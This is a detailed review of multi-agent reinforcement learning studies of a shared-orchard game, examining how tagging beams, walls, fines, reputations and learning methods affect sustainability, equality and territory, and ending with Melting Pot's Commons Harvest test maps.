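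A Schelling diagram plots payoffs against the number of people who choose one of two options. One curve gives the payoff from choosing that option, a second gives the payoff from the alternative, and a third gives the average over everybody. Perolat and colleagues put the number of non-taggers, from zero to twelve, on the horizontal axis. They estimate the payoffs by simulating groups with different mixtures of agents that can tag and agents that cannot. The diagram treats tagging as a single decision about a whole policy, which no agent in the game makes, but it shows which choice the incentives favor.

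Invented numbers make the diagram for late training easier to follow:

| Non-taggers in the group | Return of each tagger | Return of each non-tagger | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | none present | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| 7 | 64 | 34 | 46.5 |
| 12 | none present | 20 | 20 |

In the group with seven non-taggers, a non-tagger collects 34. If it became a tagger, six non-taggers would remain and it would collect 60. When an agent gains from tagging whatever the others do, tagging is the dominant choice, and the only stable outcome is that all twelve tag. They then collect 40 on average, less than the 48 they would average with six non-taggers.

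Perolat and colleagues found this pattern after 3,000 episodes. Taggers did better than non-taggers in every mixture, but the group as a whole did best with seven non-taggers and five taggers. A reviewer read the peak on the same graph as six non-taggers, but the published version still gives seven. With either number, the group does best when only some agents can tag, so tagging by everyone is excessive, a possibility that economic theory had allowed for. Every agent could tag in the main training run, which corresponds to the far left of the graph, so its recovery was probably smaller than a group with some non-taggers could have achieved.

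The claim that tagging is dominant needs slightly more support than Perolat and colleagues give. They compare taggers with non-taggers in the same group, which in the table means comparing 64 with 34. But an agent that switches also changes the group's composition, so the right comparison is between 60 and 34. The notation in *OpenSocialJax* avoids this problem because both payoffs refer to the same number of cooperating co-players. Perolat and colleagues are probably right if the gap between their curves is wide compared with the effect of one agent switching, but they give no figures for either.

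They call the all-tagging outcome socially deficient because the average is below its peak. Partial disarmament can raise that average and still leave the agents who give up their beams worse off. In the invented table, non-taggers collect 36 at the group's best point but would collect 40 if everyone were armed.

This also sets tagging apart from a standard many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which, by Schelling's definition, everyone gains whenever another person gives up the dominant choice. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a diagram showing this pattern for cooperation in Harvest, where everyone benefits as more agents cooperate. When an agent gives up the tagging beam, the effect on the others is less simple and changes during training.

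After 500 episodes, each extra non-tagger lowered the returns of taggers and non-taggers alike, so an agent with a beam benefited everyone else. Yet agents in the main run were learning not to tag during those episodes, because they gained nothing from it themselves. If the mixed groups behaved similarly, most of their shots at that stage were probably random. In that case, the early diagram comes close to the missing experiment with random removals and supports the view that thinning alone can help the group. It also suggests that the agents tagged too little at that stage and too much by episode 3,000.

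In groups with more than five non-taggers, removing one more agent's ability to tag helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. This split is hard to explain by thinning. If all twelve agents roamed one shared orchard and were hit at random, one fewer tagger would mean fewer time-outs and more competition for everyone, so taggers and non-taggers should usually gain or lose together.

The opposite effects make more sense if the two groups forage under different conditions. A tagger that keeps a good patch to itself gains when a potential challenger loses its beam. Non-taggers are left with the open ground, where more agents compete for the same apples when one fewer agent can tag.

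## Experiments that arm one agent or add walls

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents on the large open map and gave only one of them a tagging beam. They explain that an agent needed an advantage to have a chance of excluding the others. When all twelve had beams on the same map, the orchard recovered, but nobody reported an agent holding an area of its own. In another experiment, they armed all twelve again and added walls, which make parts of the map easier to guard.

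### One beam among twelve agents

The guarded corner in the opening section comes from this experiment. Perolat and colleagues trained several such groups from different random starting points. Apples generally lasted in the armed agent's patch and ran out elsewhere. The researchers also plotted each agent's return against the size of its range, and found that the armed agents collected more apples and covered less ground than the others.

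They measure range as the variance of an agent's position, which reflects how far the agent strays from its average location. If an agent spends equal time on every square of a 10-by-10 area, the variances of its horizontal and vertical positions add up to 16.5. For a 20-by-20 area, they add up to 66.5, so doubling the sides roughly quadruples the range.

Variance is a rough measure of territory. An agent that divides its time equally between two squares 20 apart has a variance of 100, although it uses almost no ground. A small range also doesn't show that an agent had the area to itself, because two agents could share the same few squares. The healthy stock could explain some of the difference in range, since an agent surrounded by apples has little reason to leave, while agents on stripped ground have to search. The evidence for guarding comes more from watching episodes.

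This experiment separates the effect of guarding a patch from the effect of thinning the population better than the open-map runs do, because a single guard can do little thinning. If it hits one rival every 50 steps, half an agent is in time-out on average. To cut the number in play from twelve to six, it would need a hit about every four steps, leaving little time for picking.

The guarded patch and the land around it also went through the same episodes, with the same number of agents. If having fewer agents were enough to save the apples, the surrounding land should have benefited too, but the unarmed agents stripped it. The guard very probably made a difference by keeping them away from one particular place. This is the best evidence from 2017 that territory protects apples, as economic theory predicts.

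The evidence would be stronger with counts of the apples inside and outside the guarded area, which Perolat and colleagues do not give. The armed agent could also settle anywhere, and in the episode they describe as typical, it settled in a corner, where the edges of the map already close off two sides. They also don't say where an agent reappears after a time-out. If it reappears far from the patch, each hit keeps the rival away for the 25 steps of the time-out plus the time it takes to walk back.

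### Who loses when one agent has the beam

The experiment shows little about how inequality arises among equals, because the researchers chose which agent would have the advantage. The other eleven cannot fire back or set up territories of their own, and they cannot recognise the armed agent by sight because all rivals look red. One reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues suggested letting agents see which of their neighbours can zap, to find out whether they would avoid those neighbours or form alliances.

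Perolat and colleagues show each agent's return but give no equality score for these groups. The score would depend heavily on how much more the guard collected than the others. It would be 0.93 if the guard collected twice as many apples as each of the others, and 0.51 if it collected fifteen times as many.

Neither number would show whether the guard had made the others poorer than they would have been without beams. The Schelling diagram for late training offers some indirect evidence. In groups with more than five non-taggers, each additional non-tagger lowered the non-taggers' returns. If this also held for the step from eleven non-taggers to twelve, unarmed agents did better with one armed agent in the group than with none.

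That would be the opposite of what Weitzman's model predicts for people who lose access to land. It could happen if the unarmed agents lost little by being kept out of a patch they would soon have stripped, while each time-out left a few more apples for the agents still in play. Without the numbers behind the curves, we can't tell how large the benefit was or whether it was more than noise.

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) armed all ten agents in Harvest instead of only one, giving five a standard beam and five a wider one. Agents trained to maximize only their own apples learned to zap each other often, and those with the wider beam did so more effectively. Demir and colleagues describe the outcome as mutual defection and do not report that the better-armed agents secured territories.

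Other kinds of privilege can make a collapse more likely. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four language-model agents draw money from a single pool that starts at $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In one version, a "king" moves last, sees what the other three have taken and may take everything that remains.

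When the four agents had equal powers, five of the six models that Borah tabulates kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, but only one did with a king. A king has no first claim on the pool and cannot keep anyone out, so whatever it leaves is open to the others in the next round. In the orchard, by contrast, an agent with the only beam can protect the apples it leaves. The comparison is loose, because Borah's agents are pretrained language models and did not learn the game from reward, but it suggests that power helps conservation only if it includes control over other agents' access.

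### Regions with one entrance, three or none

Perolat and colleagues built four new maps to study exclusion among agents with equal abilities, and trained twelve armed agents on each. Interior walls on three of the maps enclose regions where apples grow. Regions with more entrances are harder to guard.

| Map | Entrances to each region | Apples | Outcomes across runs | Agent with the best early results |
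|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, easy to guard | 1 | standard layout | unequal | lost its lead |
| Uneven, easy to guard | 1 | packed more closely in the top left region | unequal | stayed ahead |
| Harder to guard | 3 | standard layout | more equal | no advantage |
| No interior walls | open on all sides | standard layout | more equal | no advantage |

The three maps with the standard layout have the same number of apples in the same places, so differences between those maps cannot come from the supply of apples. On the uneven map, apples in the top left region are closer together and so grow back faster. In the published version, Perolat and colleagues show equality scores from different runs as a histogram. Equality was lower where exclusion was easier, and they describe the effect as large, but they give no averages.

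The comparison between one entrance and three is the most informative, because the regions are otherwise nearly the same. Removing the walls altogether changes how hard a region is to guard, but it also shortens journeys, opens up lines of fire and gives agents more ways to escape. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) used walls to divide a berry-picking game into four quadrants connected at the middle. Agents zapped each other more often there than on the undivided map. The paper's explanation is that walls make the beam harder to dodge and force agents to compete for nearby berries. More fighting on a walled map is therefore weak evidence that any agent holds a territory.

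Perolat and colleagues attribute the inequality to exclusion, but for these maps they do not report range sizes, who picked the apples in each region, or runs with the beam disabled. Such runs would show how much inequality the walls produce by themselves. An agent that happened to enter a region first could collect more than the rest because the others had a long way round, even if nobody guarded the entrance. Exclusion is still the more likely explanation, because the results differ between one entrance and three, and a beam can close only a region with a single entrance.

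The size of the effect probably also depends on the number of regions, which is four for twelve agents on these maps. If four agents held one region each and split all the apples equally, the other eight would get nothing and equality would be 0.33. With twelve equally good regions, every agent could have its own, and equality could be 1 even with complete exclusion. The inequality may therefore come from a shortage of defensible land as much as from exclusion, and the experiment did not vary the number of regions.

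### How long an early lead lasts

An equality score for one episode does not show whether the same agents do well every time. Suppose that in each episode one agent collects 110 apples and the other eleven collect 10 each, which gives an equality of 0.58. If a different agent leads each time, all twelve have 220 apples after twelve episodes, and equality over the whole period is 1. If the same agent always leads, it has 1,320 apples and the others have 120 each, and overall equality is still 0.58.

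Perolat and colleagues identified the agent with the best results in the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed its rewards through the rest of training. On maps with extra entrances or no interior walls, that agent had no advantage. On the even map with single entrances, it had an advantage that later disappeared. On the uneven map, the other agents never caught up.

The main text of the paper describes this more broadly than the appendix. It says that on both single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn exclusion could take most of the rewards "for a long time", and that on the uneven map the others never caught up. The appendix calls the advantage on the even map "transient". Both descriptions can be true, but someone who reads only the main text could easily conclude that easy exclusion is enough to give an agent a lasting lead. In these runs, a lead lasted only where exclusion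 was easy and one region was also better than the rest.

A likely reason is that on the even map, an agent that falls behind can catch up by learning to guard one of the other regions, which are just as good. On the uneven map, an agent that learns to guard a poorer region still earns less than whoever holds the rich one. The leader has to retake the rich region in every episode, but it may keep succeeding because it gets plenty of practice guarding that region and its rivals get hardly any.

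As the early lead fades, returns on the even map move towards the equality that Umbeck's theory predicts for equally strong rivals. Returns on the uneven map do not, perhaps because its walls fix the size of each territory. Miners could split a rich riverbank into smaller claims, but it is hard to hold only part of a region with one entrance.

The evidence about early leaders is limited. The plots appear to follow one training run per map, so the contrast between the two single-entrance maps could be partly chance. The leader was also chosen for having the best early results of twelve agents. Those results may have been partly luck, which could explain some of its later decline.

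It is also uncertain whether the early leader was the first agent to learn exclusion, which Perolat and colleagues assume. On the open map, agents spent most of the first 900 episodes learning not to tag. If agents on the walled maps learned on a similar timetable, the early leader may only have been a better picker. But the timetable could have differed, because a beam is more useful beside a single entrance than in the open.

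### Whether sustainability and inequality appeared together

Perolat and colleagues conclude separately that sustainable harvesting arises more readily in "privatized" zones than elsewhere and that inequality arises when exclusion is easier. Later writers have often combined the two conclusions. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who rebuilt the game for an AI Safety Camp project, summarise the finding as exclusion increasing sustainability "at the expense of equality". *Melting Pot 2.0*, which includes later maps with defensible rooms, also associates the exclusionary solution with high returns and "so much inequality".

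Others repeat only the part about sustainability. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in privatized zones but leave out inequality. Wu attributes sustainability to the "exclusion of competing agents", but describes a fall in the number of active agents, which can happen without territory.

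The evidence for the combined claim comes from different experiments:

| Experiment in 2017 | Evidence on sustainability | Evidence on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve armed agents, open map | score recovers after the collapse | score plotted but not discussed |
| Twelve unarmed agents, open map | score considerably lower than with beams | score plotted but not discussed |
| One armed agent, open map | description of a stocked patch and stripped surroundings | individual returns, with the advantage built in |
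| Twelve armed agents, four new maps | none reported | scores for each map and the fate of early leaders |

Perolat and colleagues plot both sustainability and equality only for the open-map runs, and they do not show that any agents in those runs held territories. The one-tagger experiment has a territory, a healthy patch and unequal returns, but the researchers created the inequality of power by letting only one agent tag. Easier exclusion led to inequality among equally armed agents only on the walled maps, which have no sustainability score. No experiment therefore showed equally armed agents becoming both more sustainable and less equal as exclusion became easier.

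The combined claim could still be true. An agent that holds a region with one entrance has good reason to leave some apples, and a lone agent can learn to harvest sustainably. But the regions might also have been unequal and overharvested. If rivals often break in, a guard does better by eating the last apples itself, as the calculation for the five-site patch showed. It could then collect much more than everyone else while depleting its region.

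High equality on the maps that are hard to guard is just as ambiguous. If the agents there stripped everything and ended up equally poor, exclusion may have offered a way to prevent this depletion, though with less equality. If their orchard recovered as the one on the open map did, they had both sustainability and equality without secure territories, so no trade-off was necessary.

### Later tests of the trade-off

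Later experiments suggest that sustainability and equality need not conflict. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every method tested in Harvest tended towards high equality, including agents that overharvested the apples and agents with altruistic and fairness preferences, whose harvest stayed almost constant through an episode.

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, come closer to a direct test because they report all four metrics for the same runs. They train a second network to predict which behaviour leads to better results for the group and use its predictions as the agents' rewards. In one version, rewarding efficiency alone made the group efficient, but equality steadily fell. When they rewarded both efficiency and equality, equality stayed high and efficiency did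 not fall. They do not attribute the fall in equality in the first version to territories, so it looks like a side effect of the reward that a different reward can prevent.

Demir and colleagues found a similar pattern with unequal beams. They added inequity aversion, a penalty that an agent receives when its rewards differ from those of others. Returns, sustainability and peace rose compared with purely selfish agents, but the gap between agents with wide beams and those with standard ones also grew. Agents zapped each other less, so the wider gap probably didn't come from more exclusion. A modified penalty, which compares how well each agent does relative to its own potential, removed the gap and raised peace.

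The beam also may not restore sustainability reliably. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the open-map recovery in a single run with deep Q-learning, the method used in 2017. They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that learns from recent experience without replaying older experience. Agents trained with PPO on their own apple rewards collapsed and never recovered under any settings they tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once greedy behaviour dominates, such agents see little else to learn from.

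Dougherty and colleagues trained groups of ten agents with and without tagging and tracked reward, sustainability and equality in the same runs. Tagging increased the total reward but lowered sustainability, whereas it had raised sustainability in the 2017 study. This shows that tagging can raise the harvest without making the apples last longer, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the agents and map differ from the originals in several ways.

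A direct test would train agents on each of the four walled maps, with and without the beam, and report efficiency, sustainability and equality for the same runs. It would also record how much the poorest agents collect and whether they are the same agents in every episode. If easier exclusion made the apples last longer and lowered equality, while the same walls without beams did neither, the results would directly support the trade-off. The poorest agents' returns would then show whether exclusion had left them worse off or they had only gained less from the recovery than the guards.

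## What happens when the simulation's rules change

Perolat and colleagues saw the orchard recover under one set of rules, with twelve agents and a tagging beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Other researchers have changed what a hit does, how many agents share the resource and how the agents learn. If tagging reliably helps a shared resource recover, the resource should also have recovered under many of these changes.

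Two of the studies come from DeepMind. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built a two-player game called Gathering shortly before the commons game (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave five agents a beam that imposes fines (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018). Wu used time-outs again in 2026 to study reputation. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues simulated farmers, who have no beam (*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2026). Mao and Perrault trained small language models to harvest as a team and report no tagging (*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, 2026).

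| Study | What a hit does | Cost to the shooter | Agents | Learning method | Did the resource last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | removes the target for 25 steps | none | 12 | deep Q-learning | yes, after a collapse |
| Leibo and colleagues | the second hit removes the target for a set time | none | 2 | deep Q-learning | always, because apples return on a timer |
| Hughes and colleagues | takes 50 from the target's reward | 1 | 5 | actor-critic | not with ordinary learners |
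| Wu | removes the target for a set time | none described | 10 | deep Q-learning | not without reputations |
| Hamon and colleagues | no beam | does not apply | 4 in the main runs | PPO | only in small groups, unless agents copied successful policies |
| Mao and Perrault | no tagging reported | does not apply | 7 | language models trained on the team's total | in about 2.5 of 6 patches |

The studies differ in several ways at once, so the table cannot show which rule made the difference.

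### Tagging with nothing to conserve

In Gathering, an apple returns a fixed number of steps after someone picks it, whether or not there are other apples nearby, so picking cannot destroy the stock and having fewer pickers cannot make apples return faster. Two hits from the beam remove an agent for a set time, without directly changing the reward of either the shooter or the target.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to return and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps and measured how often each agent fired while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long.

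Here is a possible explanation, using invented numbers. Suppose that one agent can pick at most 0.5 apples a step and that two agents share whatever grows. If 0.2 apples grow per step, an agent gets 0.1 while sharing and 0.2 alone. Removing its rival for a 25-step time-out gains it 2.5 apples, enough to make up for 25 steps spent chasing and aiming instead of picking. If 0.8 apples grow per step, the agent gets 0.4 while sharing and 0.5 alone. It still gains 2.5 apples from the time-out, but it now loses 0.4 for each step of chasing, so the gain makes up for only about 6 steps. In both cases, a longer time-out would make a longer chase worthwhile. Once a whole apple grows per step, both agents can pick at full speed and neither gains anything by removing the other.

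Economic theory did not settle whether agents would fight more over more plentiful resources. In Gathering, agents fought less when resources were more plentiful, because one agent could not use everything that grew.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent gets more reward by being aggressive, whatever the other agent does. Two aggressive agents took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

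Tagging also became dominant late in training in the commons game. The Gathering result shows that this can happen even when tagging doesn't help the resource. Agents in the commons game may therefore have learned to tag only to get more apples for themselves, and the recovery may have been a side effect of apples regrowing near other apples.

The amount of tagging also depended on how the learners were set up, even in the same orchard. Agents with larger networks tagged more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that discounted the future less also tagged more, since the reward for a hit comes later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience tagged less, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped them dodge more than it helped them aim.

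### Fines that leave the rival in the orchard

Harvest, the version of the commons game that Hughes and colleagues used, keeps the 1,000-step episodes and the apples that regrow only near other apples. A hit takes 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's, while a miss carries no penalty. The target stays where it is and can keep picking apples.

The five agents learned by asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a method that directly adjusts an agent's policy to favour actions that turned out better than the agent had estimated. Agents trained to maximise only their own rewards failed to harvest sustainably.

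The regrowth rule also differs, but that is probably not the main reason. An empty spot refills with a chance of 0.005 per step if one apple is nearby, 0.02 if two are, and 0.05 if three or more are. For the five-site patch used earlier, the highest steady yield is still 0.10 apples a step, and an agent still gets it by leaving three apples uneaten.

The beam is a more likely reason. In the earlier example, where a rival stood closer to the only apple in view, removing the rival raised the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.89. If a hit only penalizes the rival, the rival is still there at the next step and the shooter has lost 1 in reward. The hit is then worth −1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about −0.5. Firing would be worthwhile only if it scared the rival off and made the next view worth more than about 1.5.

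Fines could still protect the apples by deterring greedy pickers, because losing 50 is a strong reason to avoid being hit again. But the shooter loses reward for the hit while everyone benefits from the apples it saves, so a selfish agent has little reason to punish others.

Hughes and colleagues supplied a reason by changing what some agents care about. Their inequity-averse agents learn from this reward:

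$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $N$ is the number of agents, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are running totals of recent rewards that give older rewards less weight. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for falling behind others, a simple model of envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for getting ahead, a simple model of guilt. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

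Suppose an envious agent has one rival 4 ahead and three well behind. Its envy penalty is (5/4) × 4 = 5 at every step. The agent loses 1 by hitting the leader, but the hit takes 50 off the leader's running total, which removes the penalty until the effect of the hit fades. The agent therefore benefits immediately from punishing whoever is picking fastest, even if the apples saved by the punishment appear much later.

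One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty, effective policing did not develop, so the immediate benefit seems essential. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

This result is the clearest evidence so far that a beam can preserve apples by changing how rivals behave, because thinning cannot explain it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents may harvest with more restraint when trying to avoid the punisher, but do not report any agent holding a territory. The envious agent improved the harvest for the whole group, unlike the lone guard in the 2017 experiment, which kept one patch stocked while the rest of the orchard went bare.

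The group did better than ordinary learners, but it lost a large part of its gains to penalties for hits. Each hit reduces the group's total reward by 51 units, so 20 hits would more than cancel the reward from 1,000 apples.

Fines also make equality harder to measure, because an agent can finish with a negative return. If four agents finish with 60 each and the fifth with −190, the 2017 formula gives an equality score of −3, far below its usual minimum. Hughes and colleagues plot no equality scores for Harvest, so they do not test whether sustainability came with lower equality.

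### Time-outs without a recovery

Wu's agents used time-outs and deep Q-learning, like the 2017 agents, but their orchard did not recover. The average return of ten agents without reputations reached about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50. Their sustainability score fell steadily from about 480 to 260. If agents picked at a constant rate until the apples ran out, a score of 260 would mean the apples lasted about 520 of the 1,000 steps.

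These figures are averages over ten runs of 10,000 episodes each. In the commons game, the recovery began at about episode 1,500. Too little training is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless Wu's agents learned much more slowly.

Whether this counts as a failed replication depends partly on what the beam does. Wu built the game from public code by Eugene Vinitsky and others. According to *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), the beam in that code imposes fines. The code's description, as copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, now directs users to Melting Pot instead.

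Wu describes a time-out beam, calculates peace from the time agents spend out of play and defines the game's reward as never negative, so the game seems to have no fines. The paper does not give the length of the time-out, which could matter a great deal. According to *Commons Harvest*, the documentation for a rebuilt version of Melting Pot's orchard, a hit removes an agent for only 4 frames. In that time, an empty spot in a dense patch has about a 10% chance of refilling, compared with 93% during a time-out in the 2017 game.

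Wu's agents also have a much shorter view than the 2017 agents, so a guard has less warning of an intruder. The study is not a strict replication, because the view, the group size and possibly the time-out differ. But it does show that time-outs and deep Q-learning are not enough to guarantee a recovery.

The learning method still seems to matter, since Caftory and colleagues saw a recovery with deep Q-learning but not with PPO. Together with Wu's result, this suggests that deep Q-learning makes a recovery possible under some rules but not others.

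### Paying agents for restraint

Wu's study was mainly designed to test whether reputation could prevent the collapse. Agents lower their opinion of anyone they see eating one of the last two apples in view, and raise their opinion of anyone they see next to such an apple who leaves it alone. If an agent sees no apples, it lowers its opinion of everyone nearby. Firing at an agent with a good reputation also earns a bad opinion, but firing at one with a bad reputation does not.

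The simulation adds an agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step. Agents see one another in different colours depending on how they rate each other, so, unlike the 2017 agents, they can single out rivals that overharvest.

When agents had reputations, average returns rose above 110 apples and agents spent less time in time-out. Sustainability and peace therefore rose together, whereas in the 2017 recovery sustainability rose as peace fell. So an orchard can last longer even if time-outs don't remove more agents from it.

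However, these agents were no longer purely selfish. An agent that keeps a reputation of 0.5 throughout an episode receives a reward of 500 for its reputation, over four times the reward from 110 apples. Wu's reported return counts only the apples, so the reputation reward is easy to overlook. The experiment shows that learners will hold back when the reward for doing so is large enough, which is a much weaker claim than saying that gossip makes selfish agents cooperate.

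Wu also varied how far opinions spread. When all agents shared their opinions with the whole group, the harvest was largest and lasted longest, but equality was lower than without reputations. Wu suggests this may be because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to restore it. A larger share of beam hits also landed on agents with bad reputations.

Sharing opinions only with agents up to 5 squares away kept most of the gain in sustainability without lowering equality. The loss of equality therefore came from how the group used information, and was avoidable. Access to good land seems to have mattered most for inequality on the 2017 maps with walls, whereas in Wu's game an agent could lose out because of its past conduct wherever it went.

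### Hits that send a rival elsewhere

One way to separate the effect of guarding territory from the effect of having fewer active agents is to use a beam that moves the agents it hits instead of removing them. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses such a beam in Harvest, where a hit sends the target to a random starting point.

In these runs, the apples ran out sooner as agents learned to harvest efficiently. Later in training, the apples lasted until the end of the 500-step episode. The curve looks much like the 2017 collapse and recovery, but most of the groups had almost stopped firing by the end of training. The exceptions were the groups using the unmodified learning method and one of the variants designed to promote fairness.

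A fall and then a rise in how long the resource lasts is therefore not enough to show exclusion, because agents can produce the same pattern by first learning to pick quickly and then learning to hold back. But most of the methods in this study train agents towards a fair result for the group, which gives the agents a reason for restraint that the 2017 agents lacked. The test that would distinguish guarding from thinning still needs selfish learners.

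Social preferences do not always stop agents from fighting. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained agents in Commons Harvest with preferences about fairness that they could apply without seeing what others earned. In one set of runs, agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, harvested less than agents without this memory. Doubling the training from 7 million to 14 million frames hardly helped most of them.

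In one version that encouraged less exploration, the agents ended up constantly fighting with beams. Only agents trained with the others' true rewards kept improving. The 2017 agents had no memory, but giving agents memory evidently does not ensure that they use it to protect the resource.

### Farmers and free riders

Hamon and colleagues changed both the resource and the means of defending it. Their agents live on a grid of 900 squares with a pool of water in the middle. A valuable crop grows on the grid, but a weed gradually displaces it unless agents help by removing weeds or carrying seeds and water. Agents can instead eat a less valuable wild plant that needs no care.

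Groups of four agents learned to farm. They removed weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, moved about less and largely gave up the wild plant. They did so only when the wild plant was scarce and they discounted future rewards very little, by a factor of 0.999 per step. At that factor, a reward one year (40 steps) away keeps 96% of its value, compared with 67% at the 0.99 used in the commons game.

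Patience made farming possible here, but in Gathering it increased tagging. Both behaviours involve giving up some reward now for more later. A patient agent may therefore be more willing both to look after a crop and to drive others away from it.

Farming failed in groups of more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute the failure to cheaters, agents that eat the crop without helping to grow it. Exclusion should solve this problem, but giving agents an action that protects the 3-by-3 block of squares around them was not enough to sustain farming in larger groups.

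This does not show that exclusion itself failed. The main text reports how much agents watered, weeded and foraged, but it leaves the use of protection to a supplementary figure and does not explain how protection affects an intruder. Agents may have ignored the action, or used it and still lost their crops. Each use covers only 1% of the map, and agents did much of their farming around one pool of water, which may have made it hard to keep separate plots.

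When agents began each episode where they had ended the last one, farming survived in groups of up to about ten. This may have given agents a more settled place to farm, which would make the result relevant to territory. But starting near a good site also saves travelling time, and the main text does not separate the two effects.

Hamon and colleagues restored farming in larger groups by letting successful agents reproduce. An agent whose total reward passed a fixed threshold produced a new agent with the same policy, and one whose reward fell too low disappeared. The population then grew towards its limit of 32. The rule applied equally to cheaters and farmers, so it did not directly favour farming.

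The fixed threshold may partly explain why copying worked. A farmer with a good harvest can reproduce even if a nearby cheater earns more, at least until the population reaches its limit. New agents also start with a complete farming policy, so they do not have to discover each step. Copying thus gives larger groups a way to sustain a shared crop without each farmer guarding a plot.

### Two harvesters and five that wait

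In Mao and Perrault's study, agents reduced the number of pickers with no reported tagging. Seven small language models, already trained on large amounts of text, shared six patches of apples for 400 steps. A patch died for good once its last apple was gone. Each model chose from a list of short behaviours, such as eating an apple, and other software worked out the individual moves.

Before further training, the models emptied all six patches by about step 200. After training, about two of the models harvested while the rest waited, and an average of about 2.5 patches survived to the end. The team's harvest rose from about 77 apples to 98, but a reader who saw only those totals would have little idea of how much better the patches fared.

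The result supports the view that cutting the number of active pickers can preserve a resource even if nobody guards it. But Mao and Perrault rewarded every agent for the team's total, so an agent that waited received as much as one that harvested. Selfish agents would not have had this reason to wait.

If each agent had kept its own apples and the two harvesters had picked equal amounts, equality would have been 2/7, or about 0.29, much as if two owners had fenced off the orchard. A resource can therefore last a long time and be harvested very unequally without anyone being excluded. The peace score would still be the maximum of 7, because an agent that chooses to wait counts as being in play.

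## Test environments built around defensible land

Perolat and colleagues built their walled maps to see what agents would do in them. Four years later, DeepMind released Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents. In several of these worlds, agents score highly by holding a piece of land. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which had more than 80 tests. The 2022 version, described in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has more than 250 tests in over 50 worlds.

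### Tests against unfamiliar rivals

Researchers can train agents in a Melting Pot world however they like. In a test, some of the trained agents, the focal players, meet bots that DeepMind trained separately and that the agents have never encountered. The score is the focal players' average return:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $m$ is the number of focal players, $R_i$ is the expected return of player $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is a focal player and 0 if it is a bot.

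Unfamiliar bots are useful for studying territory because they have not learned to stay out of other agents' rooms. Agents that train together may learn to do this, so a guard may seem secure only because its neighbours have stopped trying to get in. Focal players are a small minority in some tests and a large majority in others, with bots filling the remaining places. The 2021 version also had a test in which copies of one trained agent filled every place.

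### Three orchards with slower regrowth

Melting Pot includes the commons game under the name Commons Harvest, with three maps. On the Open map, apples grow in patches that nobody can close off. The Closed map has rooms of apples that one agent can guard. The Partnership map has a room with two entrances, so it takes two agents to keep others out. The 2021 version had sixteen players and the 2022 version has seven. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the seven-player orchard as having four large patches and two small ones.

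Apples grow back more slowly than in the 2017 game:

| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Chance of regrowth per step, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

In Melting Pot, the best steady yield for the five-site patch used earlier is 0.05 apples a step with three left uneaten, half the yield under the 2017 rules. At the same discount factor of 0.99, keeping three apples is worth 5 to an undisturbed agent, while eating them is still worth 3. Eating them becomes the better choice once the chance that a rival strips the patch exceeds about 0.7% per step, or once in about 150 steps. Under the 2017 rules, the threshold was once in about 42 steps, so a patch needs much better protection in Melting Pot for restraint to be the better choice.

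Patches also recover more slowly from overharvesting. A patch picked down to one apple takes about 320 steps on average to grow back to three, nearly a third of a 1,000-step episode, compared with about 58 steps under the 2017 rules.

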